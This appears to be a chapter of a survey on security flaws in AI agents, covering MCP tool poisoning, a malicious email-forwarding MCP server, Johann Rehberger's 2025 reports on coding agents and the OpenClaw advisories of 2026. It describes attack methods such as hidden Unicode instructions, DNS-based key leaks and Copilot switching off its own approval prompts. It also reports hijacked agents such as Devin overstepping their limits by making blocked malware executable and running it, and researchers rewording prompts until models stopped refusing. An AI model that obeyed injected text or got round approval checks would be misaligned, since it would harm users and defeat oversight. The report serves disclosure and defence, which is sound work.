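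### Did Invariant's business affect the finding?

Invariant had a commercial reason to publicize these flaws. Its posts advertise MCP-Scan and a product called Guardrails, and it recommends its own software for keeping servers apart. In its post about GitHub, Invariant announces a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's server, but says further down that the server's code is not at fault. Its main remedy is a Guardrails rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. Users can get much of that protection for free by giving the agent access to a single repository, although Invariant considers such permissions too rigid.

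The flaw is real all the same. Potters reproduced the basic behaviour in four days, and researchers were still measuring it in late 2026. Several of those who confirmed it also work for companies that sell security or monitoring products, but anyone with a laptop can repeat the experiment. Invariant's reports are weaker evidence of how often the attacks work, because they give no success rates and the victims were test accounts.

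### The first malicious server

Attackers were using a malicious MCP server by September 2025. A package called postmark-mcp, available on the public code library npm, let AI agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi, which sells software for screening such packages, noticed that version 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier ones. Its researchers found one new line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

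Koi called this the first sighting of a malicious MCP server in real use. It published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer did not reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail. The next day a public database of harmful packages listed the package as OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm.

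Koi's account makes the theft sound larger and longer in preparation than the evidence supports. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious one to 17 September, so the developer published all 15 harmless versions in about two days. Koi describes a tool that worked flawlessly through those versions and became part of developers' daily routine. It estimated that 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, guessing that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails daily. Paubox, an email company, reported 1,643 downloads in total, but nobody has published a count of actual victims.

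Like a rug pull, the attack came in an update, but it was not tool poisoning. Snyk noted that the developer had put a backdoor in the code and did not need to deceive the model. When the agent sent an email as requested, the server quietly added another recipient. A client that displayed every tool description in full would have shown nothing wrong. Malicious skills, which are installable packages that extend what an agent can do, caused similar problems in early 2026.

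### Who is responsible?

Invariant first blamed the protocol, writing that MCP's security model had a fundamental flaw because it assumed tool descriptions were trustworthy. This was not quite fair, because the March 2025 specification (reproduced by Glama, 2025) already warned developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. It also required the user's consent before an agent ran any tool. But the specification acknowledged that the protocol could not enforce these principles, and the warning was hard to act on. A client has to show the model a tool's description for the tool to be useful, and models cannot reliably read text without being influenced by it.

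Willison argued that the weakness arises whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text, and so is not inherent to MCP. He recommended that clients let people see what a tool call will really send, that servers limit the damage a malicious instruction can cause, and that users be careful about what they install and combine. The MCP specification says there "SHOULD" always be a person able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, but Willison advised developers to treat it as "MUST", which marks a requirement.

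Some users put more of the responsibility on themselves. On Cursor's forum, in a thread also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, one participant remarked that an agent with access to a whole account can naturally reach everything in it, and that the same applied to email, calendars and customer databases. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that developers could avoid the GitHub attack by checking each action carefully. This is reasonable to ask in the GitHub case, where the user can see the proposed change and restrict the agent's access beforehand, but much less so when the dialog box hides the stolen data, as Cursor's did.

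The developer of a tool is plainly to blame for a deliberate theft like postmark-mcp. Honest developers are less responsible, but their mistakes can still give a hijacked agent a way to leak data. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes one such mistake, which Rehberger found in Anthropic's Slack server. However, repairing GitHub's server would not have fixed the problem Invariant found.

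Clients could do the most about rug pulls and misleading dialogs, because they receive both the old and the new description and control what appears on the screen. Responsibility for poisoned descriptions is harder to assign, which affects what happens to reports about them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of CVEs in MCP software, treats tool poisoning as separate from the software flaws it counts. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about tool poisoning to four vendors, who rejected all five. The researchers concluded that "no layer of the stack claims ownership of agent security".

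### What had changed by late 2026

MCP's maintainers have revised it several times since Invariant's notice, and much of the security work has gone into logins and permissions. The June 2025 revision required clients to use a safeguard that stops malicious servers from obtaining access tokens, and added a page of security advice (Model Context Protocol, 2025). *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) covers the changes up to November 2026 and warns that older servers might not have kept up. These rules control who can connect to what, but they do not stop a server with a valid login from supplying a poisoned description.

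The largest revision of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. It mainly made the protocol easier to run at scale, but two changes affect tool lists. A server must no longer offer different tools from one connection to the next, except where users have different permissions. The revision also advises clients to distinguish between tools from different servers that share a name, for example by adding the server's identifier to the name. That reduces mix-ups but does not prevent shadowing, which works through the tool's description.

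The protocol still recommends human approval (a "SHOULD") rather than requiring it. The list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes no requirement to show users a tool's full description or to ask for approval again when it changes. A server should notify clients that have signed up for such notices when its tools change, but a dishonest server can leave the notice out. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that the revision moves security enforcement from the protocol to companies' own systems and developers.

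Clients have been slow to use the information they do get. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach labels called annotations to their tools, such as whether a tool is read-only or can delete things. In March 2026 MCP's maintainers (2026) wrote that most clients still treated installation as proof of trust, and that none showed annotations when asking for approval. Clients most often used the labels to decide when to ask at all, and a draft of the same post mentions read-only tools that run without a prompt. The maintainers warned that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. GitHub and OpenAI had jointly proposed new labels for trust and sensitive data, which might help a client detect when a session contains the whole lethal trifecta. The maintainers recommended network controls or isolation to guarantee that data cannot leave.

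Models have improved more than the software around them. In November 2026 Shaikh and Montaruli published tests of 18 models in 11 frameworks, the code libraries that developers use to build agents, and directly through OpenAI's programming interface. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests. In most of these successes the agent called the attacker's tool, and the researchers confirmed that a secret had reached the attacker in 12.1% of them. Nine of the frameworks had attack success rates between 23% and 26%. The researchers inspected the code and found no deliberate defence against tool poisoning in any framework. One framework did better partly because it refuses tools with duplicate names.

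The choice of model made far more difference. Attacks succeeded 49.7% of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro and 0.4% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 5's replies sometimes identified the prompt injection, but the model then sent the data anyway. The scenarios were fixed in advance and built largely on published techniques, so an attacker who adapts to a particular model might succeed more often.

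## August 2025: one researcher's month of reports on coding agents

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had reported the image leaks in ChatGPT and Bing Chat two years earlier, published 29 posts about security flaws in AI agents. He called the series the Month of AI Bugs. Most of the posts were about coding agents, which read and edit a programmer's files and run commands to build or test software.

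Coding agents are useful targets for attackers because they read code, bug reports and web pages written by strangers, and often have access to API keys, the passwords that programs use for other services. Some, such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, run on the programmer's own computer. Others, such as Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules, run on a separate machine in the cloud, so hijacking one mainly exposes the code and keys the user has given it.

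### How Rehberger worked

Rehberger did much of the work on evenings and weekends over several months, and reported the flaws privately before publishing them, as he explained in Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). He also spent $500 of his own money on 30 days' access to Cognition's Devin, as he reported in Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*.

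Rehberger usually began by getting an agent to write out its standing instructions, which list its tools. He then looked for tools that ran without the programmer's consent and tools that could do the most harm, according to *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2025), his slides for a talk that December. He sometimes also read the product's code and had an AI model help him search it.

The idea for a series went back about two years, to the ChatGPT plugins that had let a web page misuse a user's other accounts. Rehberger thought the same thing was happening again on a larger scale, and wanted developers, testers and users to learn to recognise the common mistakes. He also wanted to put pressure on makers who did not respond, according to the series' website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025). It is harder for a company to treat a complaint about an ignored report as a misunderstanding when readers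 can compare its response with those of a dozen competitors in the same month.

### What an attacker could do

Ten of the products could leak private data, going by the list of posts in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*. The image leak of 2023 was still common. In Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, Rehberger wrote that an old demonstration of his happened to work on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. A newer variant affected Cursor, which could draw diagrams from text. A diagram could contain an image from an attacker's server, so a hijacked Cursor could send out API keys or stored facts about its user.

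An attacker could get a user's recent conversations from ChatGPT despite OpenAI's check on image addresses. The check approved a Microsoft domain where anyone can rent storage and read its access logs. Google's and Writer's approved lists had similarly included services open to the public. Rehberger left the attack text out of Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* because OpenAI had not told him of a fix.

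An attacker could run commands in eight products. Rehberger asked Devin to look into a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool on another website. Devin went to the site, downloaded the tool, which was malware, and tried to run it. When the operating system blocked it, Devin gave the file permission to run and tried again. Codex was better protected because its internet access was off by default, but one optional setting allowed connections to 71 approved domains, and anyone could rent a server on one of them. OpenHands, an open-source agent, could leak access tokens and run an attacker's program.

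Some attacks kept working after the session ended. In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, a comment in a source file could plant a false memory. Rehberger had planted false memories in ChatGPT in 2024. He admitted in Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* that during normal use he had several times failed to notice Windsurf saving a memory. The last post presented AgentHopper, an experimental virus that used programmers' agents to spread from one code project to another. It relied on flaws in Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro that their makers had already fixed, and Rehberger made it require approval before spreading.

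Four products followed instructions that the user could not see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes "tag" characters that most programs don't display but some models can read. Rehberger wrote a GitHub issue that appeared to ask only for a harmless code comment but also contained hidden text describing a function. Jules added and ran that function too, and the only warning was in the details of its plan. Invisible instructions worked less reliably than visible ones. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger wrote that, as far as he knew, OpenAI was the only company that dealt with these characters in the model or its programming interface. Companies that built products on other makers' models had to remove the characters themselves.

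One post described a more conventional mistake in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, which gives an agent access to chosen folders. The server didn't check folder names strictly enough, so the agent could get into other folders. Elad Beber had independently reported the same flaw, according to *The Summer of Johann*, Willison's (2025) summary of the first 15 posts.

### Claude Code: a leak through permitted commands

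Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read a project's files freely but normally asked before running a command. While using it, Rehberger noticed that it ran one command without asking. He found the list of pre-approved commands in the program's code and asked Claude whether any of them could leak data. Claude picked out four, all used to test connections or look up internet addresses.

A comment in a source file could make Claude Code leak an API key when a programmer asked about the file. Claude would read the key, put it into an internet name and look the name up. The lookup would reach a server controlled by the domain's owner, who could read the name. Claude refused some of Rehberger's early attempts, so he had to make the purpose less obvious. It also refused to contact addresses well known from security testing but contacted one of his own, so a tester who tried only the well-known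 addresses might have thought the product was safe.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested taking the four commands off the list. Anthropic rated its severity 7.1 (high) and reported a fix 11 days later, on 6 June. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, which he published on 11 August, Rehberger thanked the company for its speed. The flaw's public record, CVE-2025-55284, followed on 16 August, ten weeks after the fix. Few users were at risk between the fix and the public record, because Claude Code updates itself and Anthropic had forced people off older versions. OSV's advisory, *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist" and credits Rehberger.

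### GitHub Copilot: an agent that could change its own settings

In Microsoft's code editor VS Code, Copilot could create and change project files without asking, and it saved the changes immediately. One of these files held the project's settings, including an experimental option that turned off all approval requests. Hostile text in a source file, web page or GitHub issue could make Copilot turn on this option and then run any command on the programmer's computer. Rehberger first made Copilot open the calculator, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker can run programs, and then showed that an attacker could control the whole computer remotely.

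He reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced the attack and asked whether he had anything to add. He pointed out other settings files with the same problem. A few weeks later, the company told him it was already tracking the issue. It released a fix in its monthly security update on 12 August, 44 days after his report. The Embrace The Red post *GitHub Copilot* came out the same day.

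At least two other people had found the flaw, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-32853* (2025) credits Rehberger and three others and gives a severity score of 7.8. If several people found it within a few months, an attacker could have too, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation in its 13 August entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025).

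Rehberger wanted a person to approve every change to a file. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin also thought users had to stay involved. According to The Stack, he found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model in tests on Copilot Chat, but he could still trick it reliably.

### The AI Kill Chain

Many of these attacks followed a sequence that Rehberger named the AI Kill Chain. He wrote in Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* that Willison's lethal trifecta had given him the idea. First, prompt injection turns the agent into a confused deputy that uses its owner's access for the attacker. Then, in a step Rehberger calls automatic tool invocation, the program around the model carries out the tool call without anyone's approval.

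Unlike the trifecta, the kill chain describes a sequence of events and also covers attacks that steal nothing. Rehberger illustrated it with a Devin tool that shows users an unfinished website. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, a web page got Devin to use this tool to share all the files on its machine and then send the attacker the link. Devin refused at first, but Rehberger found a way around the refusal, and nothing outside the model blocked the attack.

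Makers can't reliably prevent the first step, but ordinary software can control the last step by waiting for a person to approve it. Anthropic's fix for Claude Code worked this way. The Copilot flaw showed that the approval setting also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Jules had a weaker form of approval, which showed users a plan but automatically approved it if they didn't respond within half a minute, later extended to two minutes. Some of the leaks happened before Jules had proposed a plan.

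Rehberger's conference paper on the series, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), formalises the kill chain and traces it to design failures. Makers relied on the model's output as a security control, isolated their agents poorly, and in some products never asked for human approval. The paper also criticises companies for shifting responsibility to users. For example, OpenAI warned Codex users about the risks of internet access, and Anthropic had closed an earlier report about Claude's computer-use feature because its disclaimer already covered the danger.

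### How the makers responded

The table lists the main cases, with times counted from Rehberger's private report. ChatGPT is the only case where a fix is known to have taken many months.

| Response | Product and flaw | Reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | Cursor, data leak | 30 June 2025 | Fix ready in 7 days, released after 29 |
| | Claude Code, data leak | 26 May 2025 | Fix in 11 days |
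| | Amazon Q, commands | 4 July 2025 | Fix in 13 days |
| | Kiro, commands | 15 July 2025 | Fix in 17 days |
| | Amazon Q, data leak | 5 July 2025 | Fix in 24 days |
| | Amazon Q, invisible text | 5 July 2025 | AWS reported a fix after 34 days |
| | GitHub Copilot, commands | 29 June 2025 | Fix in 44 days |
| | Amp, commands | July 2025 | Prompt fix, no exact date |
| Fix after months | ChatGPT, data leak | October 2024 | Still open on 1 August 2025, fix in place by December |
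| Open or silent | Codex, commands | 10 June 2025 | Closed the same day as "not applicable" |
| | Jules, data leaks | 21 May 2025 | Not fully fixed in mid-August |
| | Jules, invisible text | 26 May 2025 | Still open in mid-August |
| | Jules, commands | 1 June 2025 | Closed after 12 days as already tracked, no answer about a fix |
| | Devin, data leaks and commands | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answer for over 120 days |
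| | Windsurf, data leaks | 30 May 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answer |

Most of the quick fixes were small changes. Anthropic and Amazon could require approval for a few more commands, and Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes a leak through a single feature. Willison suspected that companies had left flaws open mainly where closing them would make the product much less useful. This may explain why Cognition did not cut off Devin's internet access, but not why the image leaks in Devin and Jules were left open, since Rehberger considered them easy to fix and other makers had long since fixed similar leaks in their own products.

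Amazon's cloud division, AWS, fixed its products quickly but was slow to tell customers. It had no public bug bounty, and Rehberger had to find an email address on the GitHub page for Amazon Q. AWS sent him to the reporting service HackerOne, where its AI products were not yet listed as open to reports. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, AWS then asked him to delay publication for about four weeks so that it could assign a CVE. It eventually decided not to assign one, saying that the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger said he did not understand this, and his demonstration supports him, because the programmer only had to ask about a file from a stranger's project.

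On 7 October AWS issued a bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), which mentioned Rehberger's posts and thanked him and two other finders. AWS said the attack on its code editor, Kiro, needed access to the user's computer, but Rehberger had written in Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* that the instructions could arrive in source code, an uploaded image or a tool's result. The fix made Kiro ask for approval in its "Supervised" mode, but the bulletin mentions no such check in "Autopilot".

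Many AI companies were less prepared for such reports than AWS. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Publishing unfixed flaws was risky, but Rehberger had waited months in most of these cases, and when a product's maker stops answering, its users have no other way to learn of the danger. The case for publishing was less clear with Jules, because his first post about it appeared 84 days after his report and researchers often allow 90, though Google had received the post's text a week earlier.

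### One weakness, many products

Rehberger wrote that every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities. The products came from large companies, start-ups and an open-source project, and they used models from several makers, so the flaws can't all come from one careless team. Other people independently found several of them. In December The Hacker News (2025) reported about 30 more flaws in AI code editors. These flaws combined prompt injection and automatically approved tools with legitimate features of the editors.

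But the series can't show what share of agents are vulnerable or how often an attack would succeed. Rehberger chose the targets and wrote mostly about what worked. Six products account for 18 of the 29 posts, so the number of posts overstates how widespread the problem is. He was also unusually skilled and persistent. When a model refused, he kept trying until he found a way round it, and he seldom recorded how many attempts this took. A few of his attacks failed. For instance, Cognition had turned off link previews for Devin's messages in Slack, which blocked a leak he had expected to find.

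To measure a failure rate, testers must run a fixed set of attacks in the same way on every product. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested coding editors this way with an automated framework called AIShellJack. Such tests make products easier to compare, but they may miss flaws like Copilot's, which Rehberger found by noticing odd behaviour and investigating it.

### Fixes and repeats after August

OpenAI closed the leak through Microsoft's storage service by December 2025, as Rehberger confirmed in his slides. Google had still not dealt with invisible instructions in its Gemini models, almost two years after his first report.

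Some of the flaws came back. Cursor had fixed its diagram leak in version 1.3, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) describes another leak through images in diagrams, in versions up to 1.6. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-61589* lists version 1.7 as the fix. Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's code and in November released Antigravity, a code editor based on it. Rehberger tested Antigravity within a week and found the same data leaks he had reported to Windsurf in May. He listed five flaws in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, again leaving out the attack text. After he and others reported problems, Google published a list of known issues and said it was working on fixes.

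Amazon Q had new flaws in 2026. According to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*, a settings file in a downloaded project could expose a programmer's AWS credentials. Amazon began requiring the user's approval before any MCP server could start. A second flaw from the same audit received a CVE, unlike Rehberger's reports to AWS.

In December 2025 Rehberger argued in an essay that AI companies were getting used to unsafe practices because nothing terrible had happened yet. He described this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", which people have applied to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison (2025) shared the concern and wondered whether anyone would act before an attack caused serious economic harm.

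Newer models are harder to hijack. Willison (2026) reported in June on a public challenge in which 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody got it to reveal its secret. The assistant had explicit rules against following instructions in email, and attackers could reach it only by email. Coding agents remained vulnerable that year. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and Codex, running models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When a user asked the agent to check somebody else's code for security flaws, the code took over the agent.

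## Early 2026: users and researchers examine OpenClaw

Most of the products in Rehberger's series came from companies. In January 2026, users and independent researchers began looking for security flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that one developer had started as a weekend project. Thousands of people gave it access to their messages, files and passwords before the project had a security team.

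### From weekend project to GitHub's most-starred software

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, released the agent in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later. It is self-hosted, meaning users run it on their own computer or a server they control. They give it tasks through an ordinary chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can run commands, control a web browser, and read and change files. It can use language models from any of several companies.

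A central program called the gateway passes messages between the chat apps, the model and the part of OpenClaw that runs commands. Users manage the gateway through a control panel in their web browser. They can also install skills from ClawHub, a public registry where people could publish skills without review in the early months.

GitHub users give stars to projects that interest them. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars in the four days after its last change of name, and that by 3 March it had more than any other software project. Stars don't show how many people use a program, but use was growing too. CyberInsider put the number of running copies at about 1,000 before the last week of January and over 21,000 by the end of that week.

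### Exposed control panels

The first widely reported problem was that strangers could reach some users' control panels over the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher at Dvuln, found exposed panels on 23 January, according to Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide*. He searched for the title of the control panel's web page on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet.

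*Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported hundreds of control panels on the public internet, Xcitium more than 900, and the blog HackingPassion more than 1,800. These figures overstate the immediate danger, because a panel on the public internet may still require a password. HackingPassion describes eight as completely open. Anyone who found one of those could run commands on the owner's machine and read the agent's settings.

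Many of these leaks came from how people set up their servers. O'Reilly also found problems in the software, including how it trusted connections that arrived through a proxy, a server that passes on other people's traffic.

404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* recounts how he then tested ClawHub. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" that displayed a harmless message on users' computers, to prove that he could have run something worse. ClawHub showed each skill's download count, which users could take as a sign of safety, so he wrote a script that added 4,000 false downloads. He also uploaded an image file containing a script that could take over a visitor's session on the site.

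O'Reilly tested the fake skill on people who had not agreed to take part, though it did them no harm. The test showed that strangers would install the skill, which he could not have shown on his own computer. He told 404 Media that every flaw he had found was of a kind that had affected conventional software for decades.

### CVE-2026-25253 and the Moltbook leak

In late January, two security companies independently used AI to find a more serious flaw. Ethiack set up its own copy of OpenClaw on 26 January and ran its automated tester, Hackian, on it. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) reports that Hackian found the flaw in about an hour and 40 minutes. Ethiack told the maintainers that evening and, at their request, sent them a proposed fix the next day. The fix was in the main version of the code on 28 January, a little over two days after the report.

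An AI code-review system at the other company, depthfirst, flagged the same behaviour. Mav Levin, a researcher there, combined this behaviour with another flaw he had found himself.

If a user opened a malicious web page, OpenClaw's control panel could connect to an attacker's server and send it the token that gave access to the gateway. The attacker could then read the user's data and run commands on the user's computer, even if the gateway was not exposed to the internet. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) adds that the attacker could also use the token to change OpenClaw's safety settings and switch off the approval prompts. GitHub Copilot had a similar weakness in 2025, when a hijacked agent could change its own approval setting, but the OpenClaw attack did not depend on fooling the model.

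The maintainers made the control panel ask the user before it connects to a new gateway. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 (high) and lists all versions before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable.

Later accounts did not always credit both companies. depthfirst acknowledged that someone else had reported the same bug, but the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, a notice to staff and students, names only depthfirst. It dates the first public disclosure to a news article on 3 February, five days after Ethiack's post.

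Around the same time, Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, left its database exposed. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) cites a Channel News Asia report that credits the security firm Wiz with finding it. OpenClaw's maintainers could not have fixed this leak, because the data was on another service's computers.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

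Attackers started uploading malicious skills to ClawHub on 27 January, the day Clawdbot became Moltbot. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) records 28 malicious skills uploaded by 29 January and a much larger group between 31 January and 2 February. Many of the skills claimed to help with cryptocurrency trading or YouTube videos. In the documentation, the attackers told users to first install another program, which stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys. OpenSourceMalware, which keeps records of malicious packages, found its first malicious skill within minutes because the harmful instruction was in plain text near the top of the file.

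OpenClaw copies a skill's instructions into the model's prompt at the start of a session. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that this gives them the same standing as instructions from the agent's owner. They examined a fake Yahoo Finance skill that somebody had reported in a public GitHub issue. The skill had no financial features and was designed to get the agent to give the user steps for installing a program. This resembles tool poisoning, but the attacker had to persuade a person as well as the model. OpenClaw's rules for approving commands could not stop the attack, because the user installed the program outside OpenClaw.

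Koi, the company that had exposed the malicious postmark-mcp server in 2025, carried out the best-known audit. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and checked every finding himself. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign that it named ClawHavoc. Of the other six, two could search a betting market as advertised, but a normal search also gave an attacker control of the computer. Another was presented as a weather tool but sent the agent's stored keys to an outside address.

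On 2 February Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two people who had introduced tool poisoning, found a malicious skill with 7,743 downloads. Snyk, where he now worked, reports that the skill was gone from ClawHub the next day. There may have been far fewer victims than downloads, since O'Reilly had shown a few days earlier how easily a script could inflate the download count.

### Why the counts of malicious skills differ

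News reports gave different totals for the malicious skills on OpenClaw. On 4 February, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reported more than 230. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, found far fewer. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an early estimate by Bitdefender, and SC Media's *Massive OpenClaw supply chain attack floods OpenClaw with malicious skills* reports a later total from Antiy CERT. The table shows what each of the main counts covered.

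| Who counted | Malicious skills | What the count covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | Uploads from 27 January to 2 February |
| Koi, first audit | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | Every skill on ClawHub |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 of over 10,700 (under 8%) | The registry after it had nearly quadrupled |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 of 2,556 (2%) | Public skills, judged against OWASP's list of risks |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | About 17% | Skills it analysed from the first few weeks |
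| Antiy CERT, cited by SC Media | 1,184 | Skills it linked to ClawHavoc |

Some of the counts differ because they were made at different times. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* attributes a count of at least 14 malicious skills to OpenSourceMalware, whose total later grew to 386. Koi's count more than doubled in about two weeks, but the registry grew faster, so the malicious share fell.

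Copies inflate some of the totals. One account had published 354 of the 386 skills OpenSourceMalware counted, including 28 versions of the same fake updater. The number of skills is therefore a poor measure of how many attackers there were. OpenSourceMalware also counted at least one skill that it marked as not malicious at the time.

The auditors also looked for different things. Koi mainly searched for malware, while *ClawdPwned* also flagged skills whose instructions were dangerous in themselves, such as one that collected full credit card details and made purchases without asking. None of the five skills named in its abstract appears in Koi's published list of 341, although three are in OpenSourceMalware's list. The maintainers may have deleted some of the five before Koi's audit, but each audit probably also missed skills that another caught.

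Companies rather than volunteers did most of the scanning. Koi released Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against Koi's list before and after installation. OpenSourceMalware published its records, including the accounts behind the uploads and ways to check a computer for infection. These lists help users avoid skills already identified as malicious, but they can't protect the first people to install a new one. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* found malicious skills that had got past automated scanners. By mid-February Koi had also found malicious skills disguised as security scanners.

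### What the 470 advisories were about

Besides malicious skills, which are deliberate attacks, researchers were finding many accidental flaws in OpenClaw's own code. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University classified 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced 73 of them by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the rest of February, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the earlier ones, and 247 came in March and the first half of April.

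The researchers sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw that contained the flaw.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 (25.7%) | Leaked tokens and missing permission checks |
| Connections to chat apps | 119 (25.3%) | Accepting messages from the wrong person |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 (16.4%) | Letting through a command that should need approval |
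| Tools for files and web browsing | 69 (14.7%) | Reaching files outside the permitted folder |
| Container | 39 (8.3%) | Settings that let the agent out of its isolated environment |
| Skills and plugins | 28 (6.0%) | Installing other people's code unsafely |
| The model's context window | 11 (2.3%) | Presenting untrusted text as instructions |
| Other parts | 6 (1.3%) | |

About two-thirds of the advisories are in the top three rows, which mostly concern who may use the agent and which commands it may run. A typical case involved the chat service Nextcloud Talk. OpenClaw's owner could list the people allowed to give the agent orders, but OpenClaw checked senders by either their permanent ID or their display name. Anyone could therefore give the agent orders by changing their display name to that of someone on the list. The same mistake appeared in the code for Telegram, Discord, Google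 Chat and other services, because developers had written each connection separately. For Telegram, the project's own tests had confirmed that matching by username worked, so the developers had regarded it as a feature.

The maintainers fixed the flaw by removing the name check. For Telegram, they also wrote a repair tool that replaced usernames in people's settings with permanent ID numbers, so the change would not lock out legitimate contacts.

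Command approval was harder to repair. OpenClaw compared the text of a command with a list of approved commands, but a command line accepts many ways of writing the same command. Between 22 and 24 February the maintainers fixed three otherwise unrelated bypasses that exploited this weakness. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list of forbidden commands won't solve the problem, and that OpenClaw has to work out what the computer will do with a command. A separate flaw affected the container. OpenClaw relied on the default settings of its container software, Docker, and did not stop anyone from changing them to unsafe ones. The fix added nearly 700 lines of code.

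Only 11 advisories concerned the context window, which is all the text that the model processes at one time. In one, OpenClaw copied information about a Slack channel into the developer's standing instructions. In another, a message from one agent session to another reached the model as if the user had typed it. The maintainers added a label showing where such messages came from.

The 2.3% figure may understate the danger of prompt injection to OpenClaw's users, because researchers have less reason to file an advisory about a weakness that no patch can remove. The 470 advisories show that an agent has all the security problems of an ordinary program with many users and privileges. People with conventional security skills could find most of the flaws without special knowledge of language models.

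Suwansathit and colleagues traced how an attacker could combine several flaws in different parts of OpenClaw, each rated moderate or high in its advisory, to take full control of the computer. Each fix closed one gap, but no single check in OpenClaw covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the resulting command.

### Who filed the advisories

The only breakdown of who reported flaws in OpenClaw comes from AISLE, a security company that is itself one of the reporters. AISLE checked the credits on the first 73 published advisories. Some advisories credit several people, so there are 75 credits.

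AISLE's researchers had 15 credits, and the account vincentkoc had nine. Four other accounts had between four and six each, and everyone else shared the remaining 31. AISLE calls itself the top source, but it combines three employees' credits while listing other people's accounts separately.

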